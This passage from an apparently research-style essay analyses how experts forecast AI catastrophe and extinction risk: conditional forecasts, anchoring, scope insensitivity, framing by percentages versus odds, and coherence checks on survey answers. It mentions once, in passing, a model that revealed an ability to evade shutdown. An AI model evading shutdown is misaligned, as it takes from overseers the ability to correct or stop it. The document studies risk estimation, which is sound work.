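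The individual changes don't clearly show that people responded to how surprised they were. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Six of the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, and therefore had the least to learn, lowered theirs, which is the same share (40%) as among the other 50. These counts don't measure the size of each change, though, and Parry and colleagues have not published a comparison of each person's predicted and actual forecasts.

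Forecasters responded more strongly where the trial was more directly relevant. They cut their estimates of novices' ability to carry out the full process of reconstructing a virus considerably more than their estimates of outbreak risk. Many of those who kept the same outbreak forecast may therefore have judged that novices' laboratory skills have little effect on that risk.

Experienced economic forecasters seem to handle conditions fairly well. *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019) tested whether forecasters who revised their interest rate projections adjusted their other forecasts accordingly. It found no strong evidence of systematic bias in three well-known sets of forecasts, including the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But economists revise these forecasts regularly and soon see how the economy turns out, and nobody gets that kind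 of practice with AI catastrophes.

### An experiment on anchoring

To isolate anchoring, researchers could randomly assign experts to three groups. The first would estimate only P(U), the second only P(U|C), and the third P(U) and then P(U|C). If experts anchor on P(U), the third group's conditional estimates should be closer to P(U) than the second group's.

Reversing the order of the questions for half the panel would be a weaker test. Someone who gives P(U|C) first may anchor on that answer and give a P(U) too close to it. The gap between the answers would then shrink in both orders, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that order made no difference. Random order is still useful if they compare only each person's first answer.

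The main obstacle is the number of experts required. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If forecasts vary that much within each group, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, researchers would need about 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. With 30 per group, the difference would have to be 17-fold for them to have the same chance of detecting it. A design that needs fewer experts would have everyone give both forecasts but randomize whether P(U) comes immediately before P(U|C) or several weeks earlier. Researchers could then compare the two groups using the ratio of each person's two answers, which probably varies much less than the answers themselves.

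Conservatism needs a different test because it can occur whether or not an expert has already stated P(U). Researchers could ask experts how likely C is if the catastrophe is coming and how likely it is if not, combine the answers with P(U) using Bayes' rule, and check whether the experts' own P(U|C) is lower than the result. Edwards could calculate the right answer from the chips in the bags, while these researchers would have to rely on the experts' estimates. They could therefore detect an inconsistency but not prove which number was wrong.

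Finally, the researchers would survey the same people again once it was known whether the condition had happened. To separate the effect of the result from that of other news, they could tell a random half of the panel a trial's result before its publication and survey everyone at the same time. Even this would miss a bias that affected predicted and actual updates equally, because an expert who underreacts to supposed and real evidence by the same amount will predict her own update correctly.

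No published study of AI risk appears to have run this experiment. The 2023 panels collected P(U) from everyone at the start, and Parry and colleagues gave the trial's results to everyone they re-surveyed. McCaslin and colleagues list as a next step checking, from 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they expected to. The experts in the biological risk study could be checked sooner, because the virology condition has already come true and their conditional forecasts are on record.

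## Insensitivity to severity, time span and strength of the condition

An expert may give nearly the same probability even when the catastrophe is much deadlier, the period is much longer or the evaluation result given as the condition is much more alarming. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*. It is hard to diagnose in AI forecasts because nearly the same probability is sometimes correct.

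The best-known example is a study of how much people would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds (Desvousges, 2010, *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*). People who read that the ponds affected 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundred times as many birds raised the offer by only a tenth. Daniel Kahneman's explanation was that people respond to a mental picture of a single exhausted bird with oily feathers, whatever the number. An expert who pictures one vivid AI disaster might likewise give much the same probability to any event that brings it to mind.

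### Reversing the order and moving too little

Probability theory limits how likely some events can be relative to others, whereas no rule determines what 200,000 birds are worth. If B happens whenever A does, P(A) cannot exceed P(B). Extinction by 2050 therefore cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, and extinction cannot be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity. An expert's judgments are incoherent if they give the first event in either pair a higher probability than the second.

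An expert whose estimates change in the right direction, but by too little, doesn't violate any rule of probability. Calling her answers mistaken requires a separate reason to think the later years are more dangerous than she says.

Conditional forecasts have even more freedom. An expert can give a *lower* P(U|C) for a more alarming result without being incoherent, as Ume did on finding reassurance in a model that revealed its ability to evade shutdown. The rules do limit how steeply her answers can rise. Suppose a strong result is a special case of a weak one, as "at least half of novices succeed" is of "at least a quarter succeed". Every future with the strong result and a catastrophe is also a future with the weak result and a catastrophe, so

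P(U|strong) ≤ P(U|weak) × P(weak) / P(strong)

If an expert thinks the weak result is 20% likely and the strong one 10% likely, and puts the risk at 2% given the weak result, her estimate given the strong result can be at most 4% to be coherent. Giving the same risk for both results always passes this test.

### Severity

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey had three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw at most one.

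| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version describes a narrower event than the first, yet its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians from 149 and 162 people.

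The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs, and coherent groups with similar beliefs would give the narrower event a higher median only by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance in less than one in a hundred surveys. The comparison therefore shows that the wording affected some people's answers. It doesn't show whose answers were affected, that any individual was incoherent, or how many people would have given the narrower event the higher probability if they had seen both versions.

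The doubled median also makes the effect look bigger than it was. In the group asked about control, 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. In the other two groups, the share was at least 41.2% but below 50%. A difference of at most 10.2 percentage points was enough to move the median from one popular round number to the next.

Insensitivity to severity would explain similar answers to the two versions, but not a higher answer to the narrower one. Naming a cause may have brought a mechanism to mind, as in the Istanbul experiment. Or some respondents may have misread the question as how likely extinction is if humans cannot control advanced AI. That probability, P(U|C), can be far higher than P(U), so they could have given a higher answer without misjudging the risk.

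Nearly everyone in the same survey was also asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects. They gave "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, an average of 9%. That is less than the average for any of the extinction questions, although extinction is only one of the extremely bad possibilities. These answers could still be coherent for someone who expects less capable AI to cause the extinction, and the different response formats may account for some of the gap. Comparing each person's two answers would show how many people gave extinction the higher probability.

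Superforecasters who forecast both severities gave AI extinction a much lower probability than AI catastrophe. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about extinction and about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of AI extinction at 0.38%. For 2030, the medians were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a hundredfold difference.

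### Time span

The tournament's participants forecast the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, and the superforecasters' were 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. Subtracting each median from the next gives a rough estimate of the risk each group saw in each period.

| Period | AI experts, risk added | Per year | Superforecasters, risk added | Per year |
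|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0025% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1.08% | 0.054% | 0.03% | 0.0015% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1.9% | 0.038% | 0.35% | 0.007% |

Both groups took the time span into account. The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 was 150 times their estimate of the risk by 2030, for a period less than ten times as long. Their estimates imply a yearly risk that rises about twentyfold after 2030 and then falls slightly, which makes sense for people who expected dangerous AI to arrive in the 2030s or 2040s. The superforecasters placed more than 90% of their estimated risk after 2050. Both groups gave their final answers a month before the release of ChatGPT, so these figures are weak evidence of what either group would answer now.

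The tournament was an easy test because each participant saw all three dates, which makes it easy to notice that an event can't be less likely by a later date than by an earlier one. Even so, one participant later complained that others had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues tested the Good Judgment Project's forecasters on a question with a shorter horizon, whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall. According to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), regular forecasters gave it a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. Superforecasters gave it 15% and 24%.

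If the regime survives the first three months, the regular forecasters' answers imply a 1 in 60 chance (1.7%) that it falls in the next three, down from 40% in the first three. That drop would be reasonable only if something decisive were about to happen. The superforecasters' answers imply a 9 in 85 chance (10.6%), down from 15%. If the risk had stayed constant, the six-month answers would have been about 28% for the superforecasters and 64% for the regular forecasters. The superforecasters were much more sensitive to the time span, but the question was about ordinary geopolitics, not a rare catastrophe decades away.

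Giving nearly the same probability for different time spans can also be reasonable. The AI authors' median was 5% both for extinction within 100 years and for extinction with no time limit, and their mean was about a tenth lower with the limit than without it. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. If most of the danger comes soon after that, removing the 100-year limit should add little to the probability.

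### Strength of the condition

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimate rose only about fourfold when the number of successful novices rose tenfold.

A simple model can explain all three answers without bias, although they look mildly insensitive. Suppose there is a fixed risk of 0.2%, and each percentage point of novice success adds 0.022 percentage points. The total risks are then 0.31%, 0.75% and 1.3%. A fixed risk is plausible because the outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or a skilled attacker. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way.

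Explicit risk models can produce the same pattern. In GovAI's report on bioterrorism, AI that teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks raises the number of people who could engineer a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. One reason is that the report assumes the newcomers are less likely to try. It puts the yearly rate of attempts to make a virus at 0.3 per million people with laboratory-biology doctorates, compared with 0.06 per million science and engineering graduates who have AI help. Eleven reviewers' median estimates of the yearly chance were similar, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

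In the Forecasting Research Institute's biological risk study, the median forecast of epidemic risk was 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on a written test, but 1.25% if it enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. These medians are harder to defend, because the second condition seems much more alarming: it supposes that people really can make the virus. Neither condition includes the other, so the order is not incoherent, and with 46 experts the difference could be noise. But the similarity suggests that the experts may have had the same general picture in mind for both conditions, of AI that is good at biology.

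### Risk at five benchmark levels

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* provides a more detailed test. Its cybersecurity experts estimated the criminal group's chance of success with malware for five hacking tasks in order of difficulty. Difficulty was measured by the fastest human team's time on the task. The researchers told the experts that the chance without an LLM was 25%. The table gives the final estimates of the five experts with published answers for every task. The first three discussed their estimates in one group and the other two in another.

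| Fastest human time | Expert 1 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40% | 32% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 60% | 55% | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70% | 70% | 75% | 38% | 38% |

Experts 1 and 3 lowered their estimates between the second task and the third. If an LLM that solves the third task can also solve the second, the attacker's tool is at least as good, so his chances should not fall. But Expert 1 did not accept the difficulty ranking, and thought that the third task was more tedious than creative and that an LLM able to solve the second would be more useful for malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes the assumption explicit by telling experts that the LLM reliably solves every easier task too, which would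 make a lower estimate harder to justify.

Experts 5 and 7 moved only 12.5 points over the whole range, while the other three moved 42 to 47. Their group reasoned that hacking exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many interconnected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an LLM well. Expert 5 wrote that the fourth task would have taken him or her more than four hours, but that building tools with LLMs was still hard. This expert had noticed the task's difficulty but judged it mostly irrelevant.

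The rising estimates are weaker evidence of good judgment than they appear. Some participants said seeing the tasks in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time. An expert with no idea how much a harder task should raise the estimate could produce a smooth curve by adding a few points at every step. The experts also gave their estimates after group discussion, and Experts 5 and 7 ended with identical answers on four of the five tasks, so the table may contain closer to two independent opinions than five. In the later methodology, language models standing in for experts also gave higher risk estimates for harder tasks, but this shows only that their answers moved in the right direction.

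### Testing the threshold defence

An evaluation result can be too weak to matter. Expert 4 thought the easiest hacking task added little because an attacker with a 25% chance of success probably had those skills already. Risk can also barely rise when an attack is already likely to succeed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* doesn't measure the LLM's effect on attack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, because there is little room for improvement. A capability may also add little while another obstacle remains. GovAI treats laboratory skill and attack planning as separate barriers, so someone who learns to make a virus may still fail to use it.

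An expert might therefore defend a flat set of answers by saying that all the risk lies beyond some threshold, such as AI that can run a whole attack unaided. The law of total probability offers a partial check. Suppose she puts the overall risk at 1% and the chance of crossing the threshold at 5%. If all the risk lies beyond it, she must put the risk there at 20% and the risk below it at zero. But if she answers 1% for every result below the threshold, her forecasts combine to

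0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

which is almost double her overall figure. A threshold justifies flat answers *near zero*. It doesn't justify repeating the unconditional forecast at every level.

The check is less decisive when the outcome has a distant deadline. AI that is below the threshold in 2026 could still cross it in 2035, so an expert forecasting extinction by 2100 can believe in a threshold and still give a substantial risk for every 2026 result. But a stronger result would normally suggest that AI will cross the threshold sooner, or is more likely to cross it at all, so her answers should rise with the result. To defend flat answers, she would have to believe that the 2026 result is almost no help in predicting later progress, or that the timing of the crossing hardly affects the risk.

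## Framing effects from wording and response format

Experts can also give different answers about the same event when only the wording or response format changes, which is called a framing effect. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI authors, the estimated time until a 50% chance of human-level AI was twice as long when respondents were asked for probabilities instead of years. In a survey of the public, framing changed estimates of extinction risk by a factor of nearly a million, but it is not known how far this applies to experts.

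### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of this happening reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

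Answers in both formats are points on the same curve of probability over time. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50%" when given the number of years. Yet the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away.

To get those figures, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The gap also appears in the raw answers compiled in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so the fitting did not create it. The table gives the medians, along with those for a similar question about occupations.

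| What respondents estimated | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, the median answers put a 10% chance 5 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 10 years away in the fixed-years format. For a 50% chance, the medians were 20 and 40 years. Narrower questions showed the same effect. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance by that year or earlier.

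The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A fourth survey followed in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" when AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods appeared in October 2025.

The cause of this framing effect is uncertain, but people may take hints from the numbers in the question. Anyone asked when the chance will reach 90% has to name a date, which suggests that the event will become nearly certain at some point, whereas someone asked for the chance by each of three fixed dates can answer 0% every time. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

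Question format can determine whether an expert passes a coherence check. Suppose she gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance overall and a 10% chance if machines can do every task by 2043. If she gives that condition a 30% chance, like the median fixed-years respondent, her answers imply a 1.4% chance of catastrophe if the condition isn't met. If she gives it 50%, like the median respondent in the other format, the implied chance is −2%, which is impossible, so she fails the check. Researchers might then look for a mistake in her views on catastrophe when the inconsistency came from how they asked about the condition.

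Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave half of them an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The extra wording made no significant difference to the answers.

### Tasks and occupations

A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. This order is surprising because, if an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

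Grace and colleagues doubt that this is purely a framing effect, because the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The task answers are therefore conditional on that assumption, and an expert who feared a war or an economic collapse could coherently give a later date for occupations.

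Judging by the medians, this probably explains little of the gap. Suppose a respondent gives a 30% chance that every task will be automated within 20 years if science continues without major disruption, and a 2% chance that every occupation will be, without that assumption. If automating every task means automating every occupation, the second answer must be at least 30% times the probability that science continues without major disruption. The respondent would have to put that probability below 7%, and it is hard to believe that many AI researchers were so pessimistic.

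Before the occupation question, respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further off, as support theory would predict. If so, much of the gap would still be a framing effect, but one caused by the earlier questions rather than the word "occupation".

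Finally, respondents may have understood the two questions differently. Testing the questions led Grace and colleagues to think that some people might associate physical work with occupations but not with tasks. Others might have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The respondents' examples don't fit the physical-work explanation well. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science, with 77. Healthcare practitioners, some of whom do skilled manual work, came third with 56.

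In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The definition required AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. That is close to the 2047 estimate for tasks, even though the question was about occupations. But the panelists had seen about two and a half more years of AI progress, and AI had to beat people on only 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation. Every panelist answered the same version of the question, so the survey did not test framing.

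The 2050 date also shows how easily a condition can get lost. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI without saying that the forecast assumes AGI arrives this century. An expert who sees an 80% chance of AGI this century would give it only a 40% chance by 2050. With the same 80% chance, the median expert's conditional forecast of 75% by 2065 becomes 60%, so the unconditional forecast reaches 50% between the two dates, at about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between them.

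Grace and colleagues estimated when AI would reach human level in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and extrapolating at the same rate. The median was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year estimate for every task than to the 93-year estimate for every occupation. But this was the time needed in one area, and AI could reach human level in a typical area long before it did so in all of them.

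Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and recommends combining them, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. One reason is that combining the answers would prevent selective reporting by readers, who tend to pick a single number. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the forecast for tasks, and none gave only the one for occupations. But if respondents understood the questions as being about different events, the combined date would not be a forecast of either.

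### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect on estimates of extinction risk comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. When asked for percentages, 912 college graduates gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each catastrophe. The median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction (750,000 times lower than 5%) and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI (600,000 times lower than 2%).

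The event was the same in both surveys, so anyone who answered 5% and later 1 in 15 million either contradicted themselves or changed their mind. But respondents in the follow-up used odds instead of percentages, saw examples of very unlikely events, and answered later, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed to the difference in answers.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed an experiment that would help separate two possible explanations for the drop in estimates, the example events and the odds format. One group would answer after seeing rare events expressed as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see more common events expressed as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. The first group should give lower estimates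 if the examples caused the drop, and the second group should if the odds format did.

The median estimate for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in the first survey and half of it in the second. Medians are only a rough guide to what individuals thought, but these suggest that respondents had a fairly steady sense of how AI compared with other dangers and almost no idea what number to put on the risk from AI.

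The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. If the risk stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction over the 78 years to 2100 would mean humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years. It would also make extinction this century less likely than a given newborn becoming president.

### Whether experts' high numbers are an artefact

Critics have used this result to argue that experts' high estimates of AI risk are an artefact of the percentage format. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that everyday percentages mostly describe events with a 5% to 95% chance, such as a party winning an election. Someone who thinks AI extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore choose a percentage that sounds low, such as 2%. If asked for odds instead, the same person might have said 1 in 50,000, because 1 in 50 sounds high.

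Another criticism is that the tournament's organizers showed participants earlier estimates. Their background material on AI risk listed seven, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others saw the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar figure as the extreme and didn't want to go higher.

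The list can't fully explain the experts' answers. The superforecasters had the same material, but their median was 0.38%. The AI authors' median in 2023 was 5%, even though AI Impacts says their invitation did not mention risk and linked to earlier results that gave extinction little prominence. Some of them may still have seen published estimates elsewhere.

An institute employee, replying to the criticism of percentages in a personal capacity, admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. But the employee thought the format had probably influenced the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

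The critic agreed that superforecasters and experts would be less affected by the format than the public, but asked how much less. If the odds format lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would be much more resistant than the public, but their median estimates for AI extinction would still fall to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, respectively. The large disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

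The employee's point about considered views applies less well to the 2023 survey. Only about a tenth of the AI authors said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else.

AI Impacts gives other reasons to doubt that "5%" means something far smaller. If someone's real estimate were 0.0001% and they felt they had to enter a whole number, they would presumably enter 0% or 1%. This argument doesn't answer the critic, who thinks that such people have no precise estimate to round and choose a number that sounds low.

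The other answers in the survey are a better defence. On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, and people who answered 10% or 50% are unlikely to have meant "almost impossible". If everyone who answered below 10% really meant zero, the median would fall from 5% to zero, because those people were a narrow majority. But the mean would fall by at most 5.3 points from 16.2%, so it would still be above 10%. The criticism therefore casts much more doubt on the often-quoted median than on the finding that many AI researchers see a substantial risk.

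AI Impacts also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk would give lower numbers, because they would have encountered such examples. Their estimates were similar or somewhat higher. This is weak evidence, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it. The critic adds that people who have once given a percentage may become attached to it.

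Nobody appears to have published a test of the two formats on AI experts or superforecasters. The institute's employee said a project on forecasting low probabilities was under way. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, *#200*, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. In October 2025, AI Impacts still knew of only one observation of the odds effect, from the public survey.

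### Conditions with more than one reading

Odds and percentages are two ways to express the same probability. The wording of a condition can cause a different problem, because two experts may read the same condition as describing different events. Their answers can then be far apart without either expert being incoherent.

In the adversarial collaboration, Vincent put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and Stella put it at 1% when both supposed very rapid economic growth. The definition of that growth partly explains the gap. It excluded output produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took the condition as good news, because it meant people had built very productive AI and kept control of it.

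The rules of probability require each person's answers to be consistent with each other, but they don't require two people to agree. Vincent and Stella each gave consistent answers, so both passed the check.

The same beliefs can even produce both answers. Imagine an expert who considers a thousand futures, with these invented numbers:

| Kind of future | Number of futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
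| Rapid growth, humans control the AI | 100 | 1 |
| Rapid growth, humans don't control the AI | 200 | 180 |
| No rapid growth | 700 | 70 |

Her unconditional forecast of catastrophe is 25.1% (251 of 1,000 futures). If she takes the condition to mean any rapid growth, 300 futures meet it and 181 of those end in catastrophe. Her conditional forecast is then 60%, and her implied forecast if the condition is not met is 10%. If she counts only growth under human control, 100 futures meet the condition and one of those ends in catastrophe, so the two forecasts are 1% and 27.8%. Both sets of answers satisfy the law of total probability, although the condition greatly raises the risk on the first reading and nearly eliminates it on the second.

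She does make a mistake if she changes her reading between questions. Suppose she first reads the condition as any rapid growth and gives it a 30% chance, then notices the words about human control and so answers 1% for the catastrophe. Her implied complement becomes 35.4%, which matches neither reading but passes the check. Researchers could discover the mistake only from her explanation or by asking her directly for the risk without the condition.

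Vincent and Stella may have disagreed about the world as well as the wording. Researchers could find out by asking both about all three kinds of future. Similar answers would mean the wording had caused the split.

An ambiguous definition can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues asked skeptics and concerned participants how likely "powerful AI" was by 2100, defining it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median answer was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said the two groups might still disagree about how capable such a system would be. If the skeptics had a much weaker system in mind, the two medians are forecasts of different events.

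## Ways of asking that reduce incoherence and bias

Researchers can remove many contradictions from an expert's answers by asking extra questions or showing her what her answers imply. There is much less evidence that these methods make forecasts more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "little experimental evidence on how best to elicit conditional forecasts". Experiments published since then have mostly studied laboratory subjects and language models, not AI experts.

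### Prompts to revise

Suppose an expert answers 5% for P(U), 40% for P(C) and 20% for P(U|C). Her answers imply an 8% probability for "C and U", which is more than she gave U alone, and a probability of −5% for P(U|not C). The automatic check in the conditional trees survey would have caught this and prompted her to revise.

She could fix the contradiction by lowering P(U|C) to 12.5%, lowering P(C) to 25% or raising P(U) to 8%. But each of these leaves no risk at all if the condition fails. If she thinks the risk in that case is 2%, she has to change more:

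| What she changes | P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not-C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(U\|C) | 5% | 40% | 9.5% | 2% |
| P(C) | 5% | 16.7% | 20% | 2% |
| P(U) | 9.2% | 40% | 20% | 2% |

These are very different views. Suppose C is a bad evaluation result. In the first row, the result would nearly double her estimate of the risk. In the second, it would quadruple her estimate, but she thinks the result is unlikely. In the third, her estimate of the risk today is nearly twice what she first said. A regulator who planned to halt deployment once the risk passed 15% would halt after a bad result in the second and third cases but not in the first.

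A revision prompt could easily make her numbers coherent without improving her thinking. She could replace 20% with 12.4%, just enough to pass the conditional trees check. Her answers would then imply that the risk without the bad result is about 1 in 1,500, and nobody would ask whether she believed it. She couldn't have chosen the third repair, because the survey locked her opening P(U).

A better prompt would state what the expert's answers imply. Stan Pinsent suggested something similar in a comment on a post by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. If someone puts extinction from biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the survey would display that she attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and let her amend her answers. The expert above attributes 160% of the catastrophes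 to futures with a bad evaluation result, and telling her so would show her the problem without hinting at which number to change.

Some evidence suggests that working on the numbers can improve thinking, though it consists of people's impressions. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence in a safety case, but thought that trying could lead to a better case. Many of the experts whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed said that building a conditional tree made them think in new ways. In the model of *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020), people always reason better about contingencies once outside information rules out some possibilities, but a revision prompt doesn't supply such information, so the model doesn't guarantee that it will help.

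Researchers could test the objection by showing the prompt to a random half of a panel, then asking everyone for P(U|not-C) a few weeks later. If the prompt had only led experts to adjust their numbers to be consistent, the later answers would fit the experts' other answers no better in the prompted group than in the unprompted group.

### Asking for both branches

In a two-branch survey, experts give P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not-C), then see the P(U) that these imply. This addresses the main weakness of one-branch surveys, in which the implied P(U|not-C) may be a number the expert would reject. The expert above would see 9.2% next to her original 5% and have to decide which she believed.

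Combining two branches can also reduce random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for how the error in a combined estimate depends on the errors in its parts. Suppose an expert's direct estimate and each of her branches are typically off by 5 percentage points, her P(C) is typically off by 10 points, and the branches differ by 10 points. If C is 50% likely and the errors are independent, her combined estimate is typically off by only about 3.7 points. If C is very unlikely, the combined estimate is almost entirely P(U|not-C), so she gains almost nothing by combining.

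*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) found that estimates calculated from subjects' conditional answers were more accurate than their direct estimates, and more stable when subjects repeated the questionnaire. Combining the answers seemed to help by reducing random errors and overly extreme estimates. But in a 1988 experiment by Wright, Saunders and Ayton, calculated forecasts were no better than direct ones. This may be because the 1988 study multiplied probabilities to get those of compound events, whereas the 1996 study took a weighted average of two branches, in which errors partly cancel. Making estimates less extreme may also not help with AI extinction, because a skeptic's 0.1% is extreme and could still be right.

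Two-branch questions could also make experts update too little. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found that laboratory subjects treated hypothetical signals as less informative and had more trouble comparing contingencies when the signals were asymmetric. Evaluation results are often asymmetric, since finding dangerous autonomy would be strong evidence, while not finding it might only mean that the evaluators hadn't looked hard enough.

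Another problem with displaying P(U) is that an expert can adjust one branch until the total matches her earlier answer. Researchers could detect this by recording her branches before showing her the total.

### Joint tables and scenario grids

A joint probability table lists every combination of the events, with totals for each row and column. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that such a table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. It is easy to see why if the expert's original answers go into one:

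| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad evaluation result | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| No bad result | −3% | 63% | 60% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The first column adds up to 5% only if one cell is negative.

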